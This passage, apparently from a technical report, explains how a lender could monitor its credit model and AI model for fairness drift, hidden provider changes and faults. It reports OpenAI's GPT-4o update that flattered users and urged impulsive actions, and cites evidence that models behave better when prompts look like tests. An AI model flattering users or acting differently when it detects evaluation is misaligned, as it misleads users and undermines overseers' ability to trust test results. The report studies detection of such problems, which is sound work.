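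Smaller gaps take longer to detect. A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. For a gap of 4 points, the standard error has to fall to 1.4 points, which takes about seven weeks of applications. With only one week of applications, the test would detect a 4-point gap 19% of the time. A 1-point gap would take about two years to detect. Adding majority applicants would hardly help, because the 200 minority applicants account for 90% of the variance.

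### More groups, more false alarms

Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in a subgroup, which is a reason to divide the data further. If the lender combines two sexes, five age bands and four regions, it has 40 subgroups, each with about 50 applicants a week. Testing every subgroup weekly with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false alarms a week even if the model had no bias.

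When many subgroups are tested, the Bonferroni correction prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps much harder to detect. With 50 applicants a week, a 4-point gap between one subgroup and everyone else takes about half a year to detect with an ordinary 5% test and a full year with the corrected one. Dolin and colleagues recommend less strict methods that limit the share of false alarms among all alarms. Even so, it makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, based on known risks, and treat gaps found in other groups as leads to check on new data.

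### Possible causes of a gap

The 8-point gap would be real if it persisted, but it could arise even if the model treated similar applicants alike. Suppose the model approves 70% of applicants with high incomes and 45% of the others, regardless of ethnicity. If 68% of majority applicants and 36% of minority applicants have high incomes, the approval rates are 62% and 54%.

A lender's model may be biased even if differences in income explain why it approves fewer minority applicants. Income may predict repayment less well for those applicants, or a different measure might predict it equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Equal approval rates don't prove equal treatment either, because if minority applicants are better qualified, a lender could hold them to a higher standard and still approve both groups at the same rate. An investigator would compare decisions for applicants with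 similar finances, and later compare the groups' default rates at the same predicted risk. If minority borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default only 3% of the time, the model overestimates their risk.

### When group membership is unknown

All of these calculations require the lender to know who belongs to which group. Its files probably contain every applicant's age but not their ethnicity.

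The simplest remedy is to ask applicants to volunteer the information. If 40% answer, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 17 weeks instead of seven. People who answer may also differ from people who don't, particularly if the lender asks after announcing its decision. The lender should ask beforehand and keep the answers away from the model and the loan officers.

A trusted third party can hold the group data instead. Applicants give their ethnicity to, say, a university institute, and the lender sends the institute its decisions under code numbers. The institute returns only the approval rates for each group. This keeps the lender from misusing the data, but it doesn't help when people decline to answer.

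A group can be inferred from an applicant's name and address without the applicant's cooperation. A common method starts with how often people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts that probability using the make-up of the neighbourhood. It mislabels many individuals, and these errors affect the estimated gap. Suppose the software labels 200 of the week's applicants as minority, 60 of them wrongly, and misses 60 real minority applicants. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the 8-point gap appears as 5.3 points, and detecting it takes more than twice as much data.

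Errors can also make the measured gap larger than the true one. Minority applicants whom the software recognises may live in poorer neighbourhoods than those it misses. If the lender approves 48% of the 140 and 68% of the 60, the true gap is still 8 points but the measured gap is 10. Nobody can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low without knowing the true ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants.

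### The EU permission to process sensitive data

European data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a lender can compare age groups under the ordinary rules. Guessing ethnicity from a surname probably counts as processing special category data.

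The EU's AI Act of 2024 limited its exception for bias detection to providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that bias can also result from what a deployer does, or arise in systems outside the high-risk class. For the lender, the change matters mostly for systems it buys or rents, such as the assistant.

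The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must limit reuse of the data and protect it, for instance by pseudonymising it. It must control and document who has access, and must not share the data with any other party. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data. The new provision for deployers and other systems creates no duty to look for bias.

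Two of these conditions are awkward for monitoring. Because the rules ban access by other parties, a lender that collects ethnicity data under this permission can't pass it to the university institute, which would have to collect the data itself on another legal ground, such as explicit consent. The deletion rule suits a single investigation better than a monitor that runs for years. The lender could perhaps keep weekly totals for each group and delete the individual records, if the totals are truly anonymous. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind. Their caution is understandable, because a biased lender could use a file of applicants' ethnicity to discriminate.

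### Fairness drift

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that drifts differently across groups. The largest study of it covered here, *Emerging algorithmic bias* by Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), used 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured each model's performance by patients' self-reported race and sex every quarter for ten years.

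Every model ran in two versions, one of which stayed unchanged. For the other, an ADWIN detector monitored calibration for all patients together, and when calibration worsened, the software could recalibrate the predicted risks on recent cases. It did so twice for the mortality model, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model.

| Gap | Model left alone | Model with updates |
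|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Returned close to its initial size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Grew | Still grew, though accuracy improved for both |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Shrank, because calibration worsened for men | Stayed about the same |

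Updating for overall performance returned one of these four growing accuracy gaps to its original size and reduced another. The calibration gap in the last row shows that a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better model. Without updates, the pneumonia model appeared fairer only because its predictions for men got worse. The updates kept the gap open because they improved predictions for men more than for women. Men made up 91% of the cases, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly fits men.

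The updates were also too simple to remove many kinds of bias. Recalibration changes what a given score means for everyone, so a man and a woman with the same old score get the same new one. The study didn't test full retraining, which could remove more bias or do more harm. Because only 1% of patients died, the mortality model's accuracy gap mostly reflects how many survivors it flagged in each group. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some gaps are inevitable when one cut-off is used for groups with different outcome rates. They could not analyse other racial groups because even 1.74 million cases included too few from those groups each quarter.

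### Fairness that moves while the model stands still

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines the full replacement of a model. Cook County, Illinois, bases property tax on each home's assessed value, and has long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. It replaced its simple regressions and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023, so Liu could compare areas that had the new model with areas that didn't have it yet.

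In Chicago before the change, if one home sold for twice as much as another, its assessed value was typically a 26% smaller share of its price. The new model reduced that gap to about 14%. The evidence for this improvement is moderate, with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08 depending on the specification. In the northern suburbs, where the old assessments were already fairly accurate, the new model made no meaningful difference to this gap.

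In 2017 the southern suburbs were about as unequal as Chicago, with a 27% difference. That fell to 23% while assessed values stayed the same, because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods and moved closer to their inflated assessments. The new model introduced in 2023 had no detectable effect on fairness. Price growth had just stalled in the cheapest neighbourhoods, so values based on prices from the boom were too high there.

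A lender that retrains its credit model after a few good years could make the same mistake with borrowers whose incomes have just stopped rising. Liu concludes that audits should happen when the market moves, rather than on a fixed schedule like New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools. That is good advice where prices are public, but a lender would probably want regular checks too, since it may not know which economic changes matter.

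Evidence from credit scoring is thinner. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the gap in selection rates between racial groups varied from about 1 to 3 percentage points across test years and changed most around a simulated recession in 2020–2021. A lender of the size considered here would need about 12 weeks to detect a 3-point gap. Recalibrating by group reduced the gaps without lowering the model's ability to rank borrowers, but using ethnicity to adjust a credit decision would be illegal in many countries.

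### Did the update reduce the gap?

The obvious way to test whether retraining made a model fairer is to run the old and new models on the same fresh cases and compare the sizes of their fairness gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026) study this test in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*.

Ignoring the sign of a gap makes small gaps look larger than they are. If the lender approved both ethnic groups at the same true rate, its weekly gap would be positive in some weeks and negative in others, but its absolute size would still average about 3 points. In an example by Ceross and Zhu, an old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance inflates the old model's measured gap by 2 points and the new one's by almost nothing. The audit therefore shows an average increase of 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces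 the random variation in this estimate but doesn't correct the error.

They also simulated 2,000 audits of detection rates over ten periods of 1,250 cases each. A standard method of calculating the margin of error produced a clear result in only 81 audits, 3 of them wrong. Another method, applied to the same data with margins of the same width, produced 419 clear results, 43 of them wrong. Of those 43, 13 wrongly indicated that the gap had shrunk.

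The lender should treat most audits of this size as inconclusive. It should decide beforehand how large a reduction in the gap would count as meaningful. It should also record each group's rate and the direction of the gap. Otherwise it could mistake a smaller gap that came from refusing more majority applicants for progress.

### Paired prompts for language models

The assistant does not approve applications, so it has no selection rate. Its advice could still be biased, for example if it encourages some customers to apply and tells others to save first. A paired-prompt test sends the model the same question twice, changing only a cue to the customer's group. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses this design with age, gender and nationality, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the cue.

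Suppose the lender sends the assistant 500 questions, each in two versions, one with a typical majority name and one with a minority name. In 460 pairs, the assistant encourages both customers or neither. In 28 pairs it encourages only the majority customer, and in 12 only the minority customer. If the name had no effect, the 40 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Overall, the assistant encourages majority customers 3.2 percentage points more often. With two separate sets of 500 questions, that gap would be only about one standard error, so pairing makes the test much more sensitive.

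The result of a bias test depends heavily on the cue used to signal the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four cues for the same group (a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label) and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions about bias. In one medical question, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss, and the model's stored notes contain either the name Tyrone or the statement that the user is a Black man. The study also used 5,000 legal questions, built from 197 scenarios and 63 cities.

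*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) suggests that models do not connect a name or a conversation history with the group that an explicit label would state. Cues also had a stronger effect in the user's message than in the standing instructions, although an earlier study had found more bias from the instructions. A lender that tests only names could therefore miss bias that depends on dialect.

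### Test prompts and real customers

Real customers rarely state their ethnicity, and their questions differ in more than one word. They may write in a second language, ask about other products or continue the conversation for twenty messages. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) criticises tests based on fixed templates because they match real use poorly and give only a snapshot of a changing system.

Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models divide aid money, cites evidence of this from questions about gender. It also reports that earlier bias audits reached contradictory results, even for the same models. It therefore presents its cases in both an obvious and a disguised form. The mix of test cases can also affect how much bias an audit finds. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that disparities looked smaller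 on 512 cases with balanced groups and outcomes than on data with their natural proportions.

The lender can avoid some of these problems by building its pairs from real questions, with personal details removed, and sending them through the same software that customers use. It also needs to review live answers. Because it knows the age of customers who log in, reviewers can read equal numbers of conversations with customers under and over 60. If the assistant makes a mistake in 1.9% of conversations with younger customers and twice as often with older ones, reviewers need about 1,200 conversations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading all 2,400 would take 120 hours at three minutes each.

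A judge model would be cheaper, but it may be biased. If it wrongly flags 1.5% of sound conversations with younger customers and 3% of those with older ones, perhaps because older customers write longer messages, its results will show a gap of about 1.5 points that doesn't exist. The lender therefore has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each group. Reviewers should also compare conversations on the same subject, since older customers may ask harder questions. A paired test avoids that problem because both versions ask the same thing. If a gap appears in live answers but not in the pairs, that points to differences in what customers ask or how they write.

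## Detecting changes made to the model or its software

The lender's assistant can get worse even when customers ask the same questions as before. Somebody may have changed the model, the software that runs it, a setting such as how long the model reasons before it answers, or the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation). Tests for drift in user data can't detect such a change.

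The lender makes some of these changes itself, such as edits to its system prompt. The provider of the rented model makes most of the others, often without telling anyone. The most detailed public accounts of such changes come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had to explain to users why answers had got worse.

### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs. On 5 August, routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 August, engineers put a faulty configuration on some servers, which caused Claude to occasionally write Thai or Chinese characters in English replies or make obvious syntax errors in code. At about the same time, engineers changed the code that chooses each next token and removed an old workaround that had been hiding a compiler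 fault. As a result, the software could drop the most probable token.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

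Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The lender would have the same difficulty. If 100 of its customers complain in a normal week, give or take 10, and 2% of customers who get a faulty answer complain about it, a fault in 0.8% of its 50,000 weekly conversations would add only 8 complaints, too few to notice. A fault would be obvious if it affected 16% of conversations, because it would add 160 complaints.

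Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides a fault that affects few requests. If misrouted requests got a right answer 50% of the time instead of 70%, the overall rate of right answers would fall by 3.2 percentage points in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, and by 0.16 points when 0.8% were.

Finding the causes was slow too. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change, because the change looked routine. A dated list of every change, shown beside complaint counts,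 might have helped, and the lender could keep one cheaply.

Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms by 16 September. It withdrew the other changes between 2 and 12 September. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is the right place for them because a test on a separate server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

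### Anthropic, March and April 2026

The next decline came from changes to the Claude Code product rather than to the servers behind it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three decisions.

| Change | Purpose | Effect | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
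| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after an hour's pause | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of replies | Less wordy output | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic's tests had measured the effects of the cut in reasoning effort, which were slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company judged the trade worthwhile, but its users disagreed.

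The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that completes a task in ten minutes could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and it now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

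A line in the system prompt told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the line at once.

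User reports were decisive in both years. In 2026, Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Such examples are more useful than a count of complaints because engineers can use them to find the cause. The lender could add a "report this answer" button that attaches the conversation trace, with the customer's permission.

None of the three changes affected the developer interface, so the lender's assistant would have worked as before. But the lender has its own system prompt, and an instruction there to keep replies short could just as easily make the assistant omit a warning about loan terms.

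### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI had some warning before it released a bad update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

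Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company relied on the A/B results and released the update despite the testers' concerns.

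The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on similar ratings. A flattering model would do well in both training and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that flattery was the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that the update was a mistake, and it began rolling it back the next day. It has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. This seems wise but may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, so readers can't calculate the false alarm rate.

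### Why a fixed test set misses a small decline

The obvious safeguard is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which engineers run before and after each change. Suppose the assistant gets 70% right before a change and its true rate afterwards is 67%. If the engineers draw separate random questions for each run, the number they need per run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

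where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 allows a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With 0.70 and 0.67, n is about 3,750, so the engineers need 3,750 questions before the change and another 3,750 after it.

A set of 500 questions is much easier to write but would detect a 3-point decline only about one time in six. Detecting a 1.5-point decline takes roughly four times as many questions as detecting a 3-point one, or 15,000 per run. So an evaluation that shows "no regression" may have had too few questions to detect one.

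### Asking the same questions again

Engineers can detect changes much better by asking both versions the same questions. Some questions are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both. These questions add noise when the versions are tested on separate samples, but cancel out when both get the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a 2026 paper from Amazon by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, applies a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Like the paired-prompt test for bias, McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two versions differ. An invented run of 1,000 questions shows how it works.

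| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 635 | 65 |
| Wrong before | 35 | 265 |

The score falls from 70% to 67%, and 100 answers flip, 65 of them from right to wrong. If the model were no worse, the flips should split about evenly between the two directions. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in 500 tries, so the decline is very probably real. Someone who treated the two scores as separate samples would calculate that chance alone produces a fall this large about 7% of the time, and might dismiss it.

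If the model hasn't got worse, the variance of the difference between the scores is the share of flipped answers divided by the number of questions. Kübler and colleagues give the example of a model with 50% accuracy and 10% flips, where the variance is a fifth of what it would be with different questions in each test. In the lender's case, about 870 questions asked twice would be enough, instead of 3,750 new ones each time.

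One of the paper's experiments quantized the open model Llama 3.1 8B, storing some of its intermediate numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks, and the paired test put the probability of such a result without a real decline at about 2 in 100,000. The paper reports that even a 0.3% drop can be significant, but a company shouldn't expect to detect one with a modest test set. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point decline takes about 87,000 questions, and it still takes about 17,000 if only 2% change.

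Flipped answers alone don't prove that the model or its software changed. A model can answer the same question differently even when engineers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. They can change one token, which can alter the rest of the answer. The lender should therefore run its questions twice before any change to learn how many answers flip without one.

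Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since these cost money and add no information about a decline. The researchers could remove almost half the questions in one large benchmark and keep most of those that flipped. Applying this too freely would be a bad idea, because a question that never flips after quantization might well flip after a change to the system prompt.

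Adding test questions doesn't help if none of them can expose the fault. No number of algebra problems would have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, and no number of short coding tasks would have triggered a bug that occurred only after an hour's pause.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Running hundreds of questions every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a hosted model. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These logarithms carry far more information than the chosen token alone, because they can shift noticeably while the token stays the same.

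Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turn these numbers into a monitor.

1. The monitor sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for a single token in reply, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them.
2. It repeats the request N times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the software gives it the lowest value on that list.
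3. For each token i, it averages the log-probability in each period. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between these means:

   S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|,

   where n is the number of different tokens observed.
4. It pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

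Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2, −2.1 and −3.5 in one week and −0.3, −1.8 and −3.7 in the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and their average, S, is 0.2. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits of the pooled data give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the monitor reports a change. This permutation test needs no assumption about how the log-probabilities fluctuate.

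To measure detection, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. AUROC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. The costs assume hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
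|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (MET) | The text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The saving is very large, but the advantage in detection over the algebra questions is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The advantage is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and MET needed half. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a method of further training that changes a model very little.

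The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because anyone can download a fixed copy.

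Nobody has confirmed these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected cases. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it must also have missed many smaller changes.

The method has other limits. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the test, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

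Intermittent faults are hard to detect with periodic test requests. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests, a day's 24 test requests will usually all be routed correctly. A monitor on the developer interface would also have missed all of the Claude Code changes of 2026, because they were made in the product.

A detected change is not necessarily harmful. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The monitor will also report a change when a provider replaces a model with a better one. The lender could use a cheap monitor of this kind and run its 870 questions only when the monitor reports a change.

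### Monitors that need only text

Two methods from 2026 work on endpoints that return no log-probabilities. One, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a model nearly always gives the same reply to an ordinary prompt, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens are tied, rounding errors determine which one the model returns, so the reply varies between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing in the replies.

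The method, called B3IT, finds such prompts, or border inputs, by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new replies to each. If two tokens each appear half the time, all three new replies to a prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in the same test only about once in 1,000 tests.

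On altered open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 and $67 for the best other text-only method. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. The notice confirms only one of the eight changes, but this is still better confirmation than log-probability tracking received.

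*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which compares sets of short replies. It sends 800 requests at a time, turns the replies into embeddings and measures how far the new set is from a stored one. It adds up the evidence over time with an anytime-valid test, like those used to detect drift. In trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

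In live use, the monitor detected a change at nearly every check of Kimi K2 on one provider's servers, and none on the servers of Moonshot, the model's developer. When the monitor raised an alarm about another provider, Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a failure. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on who runs it, and a lender that switches providers should repeat its tests.

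### When only some requests go to another model

A dishonest provider could save money by answering, say, one request in ten with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply is under it. Honest providers use different temperatures and default instructions, which shift the scores of all replies together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

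On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The test is weakest when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model. In one setting, with the previous release from the developer's own platform as the substitute, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the lender couldn't use the test on a closed model.

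### What a model name refers to

These monitors are needed partly because a model's name does not always refer to the same system. OpenAI offers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for customers who want a fixed version. Its older developer interface also returns a code with each reply that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests under six model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name, including the dated ones, produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies.

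It isn't clear how much the differences matter to users. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, and two different codes may stand for servers that behave alike. Log-probability tracking found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for that model name the following spring. The periods differ, but most of these configurations probably give nearly the same answers, or differ too little to cross the monitor's strict threshold.

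If an auditor repeats last year's test and gets a worse result, the dated model name in the lender's traces isn't enough to show whether the original test was wrong, the auditor's method differed or the system changed. A provider could settle whether the system had changed by running the model in secure hardware that signs each reply with a code tied to the exact weights and settings. This would require the provider's cooperation and a lot of engineering. In the meantime, the lender can store the model's replies to a few fixed prompts with every test result, so that a later auditor can compare replies as well as model names.

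## From an alarm to a decision

On a Tuesday morning, the lender's monitoring software raises an alarm because the credit model approved only 53% of Monday's 400 applications. The usual rate is 60%, and chance alone would produce a fall this large on about one day in 400. Somebody has to find out whether the fall is real and what caused it, then decide what to do.

### One alarm, from signal to closure

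The engineer on call first checks whether the alarm is correct. The number of scored applications matches the number received, and the raw records give the same approval rate as the dashboard, so the approval rate has in fact fallen.

To find the cause, the engineer splits Monday's applications into groups. The model approved 120 of the 200 that came through branches and by phone, which is normal, but only 92 of the 200 that came online. It approved 90 of the 150 online applications that stated an income, but only 2 of the 50 that had a blank income field. Those 50 all came from the lender's mobile app. The lender's dated list of changes shows that a new version of the app went out on Sunday night. This version sends income under a new field name, so the scoring software found nothing under the old name and entered zero.

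Before anyone repairs the app, the lender can limit the harm by holding back unsent refusals and passing all applications from the app to loan officers. At 20 minutes each, 50 applications a day take about 17 hours of work, so three officers can manage for a few days.

To fix the problem, the lender restores the old version of the app. The model then rescores the 50 applications with the correct incomes and approves about 28 more of them. The lender contacts anyone who has already been refused by mistake.

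The engineer closes the case after the approval rate has stayed near 60% for several days. The record includes the time of the alarm, the evidence, who chose the remedy, how many applicants the fault affected and how the engineer confirmed the repair. It also lists a new check on blank income fields, which would have caught the fault on Monday morning.

Most investigations are harder than this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. The most common problem, found in 31 of them, was locating a fault among connected components. People still do most of the investigating, although software now handles most detection and alerting.

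Past cases offer limited help. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, who mostly described faults that nobody else had encountered. One had forgotten to remove apostrophes from a language model's text. Another found that half the values in one input had been missing for a long time.

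### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent change to the model, prompt or software | Doesn't help if customers or the economy changed |
| Switch to a simpler system | An unknown cause, or a main system that is down | Less accurate, and someone has to keep it ready |
| Change a threshold | Risks that have risen or fallen for everyone alike | Doesn't improve the model's ranking of applicants |
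| Send cases to people | A fault confined to cases that software can pick out | Staff can take only so many |
| Retrain | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Needs recent labels |
| Withdraw the system | Serious harm that no other remedy stops | Customers lose the service |

Rolling back the credit model that Tuesday would not have helped, because nobody had changed it. Retraining it on the faulty records could have made it worse, since it might have learned that people with no income repay as well as anyone else.

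Automated responses often ignore the cause of an alarm. Naveed and colleagues found mainly guardrails and automatic retraining, which usually carry out a preset action. Retraining after every drift alarm also wastes labels, as Oda's experiment showed for covariate drift.

Changing a threshold is quick, and sometimes it is enough. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, and a recession makes every applicant one and a half times as likely to default as the model predicts. Lowering the cut-off to 6.7% restores the old limit on real risk. A lower cut-off wouldn't help if only self-employed applicants had become riskier, because the lender would then refuse many safe employees and still underestimate the risk of the self-employed. Raising the limit that triggers the alarm stops the alarm but leaves the fault in place.

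Whether people can take over from the assistant depends on how many conversations there are. If an employee needs six minutes to answer a customer, the assistant's 50,000 weekly conversations would require about 130 full-time staff. The 19% about new loans would require 25, which a lender might manage for a week.

Engineers often prefer to correct the model's output with a hand-written rule, a remedy that isn't in the table. One of Shankar and Garcia's interviewees had a model that kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Relabelling the training data would have taken far too long, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Such rules accumulate, and another engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody knew what else might fail. The lender could give each rule an owner and a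 review date when adding it, while somebody still remembers the reason for it.

Several interviewees also kept an older or simpler model ready to take over. For the credit model, this could be a short scorecard based on income, existing debts and missed payments. For the assistant, it could be a page of fixed answers and a phone number.

### The alarm budget

Suppose the lender checks 40 metrics every day, each with a 1% false alarm rate. In 30 days it runs 1,200 checks and gets about 12 false alarms, with at least one on a third of days. If a real fault occurs every two months, staff see 24 false alarms for each real one, so ignoring an alarm would be correct 96% of the time.

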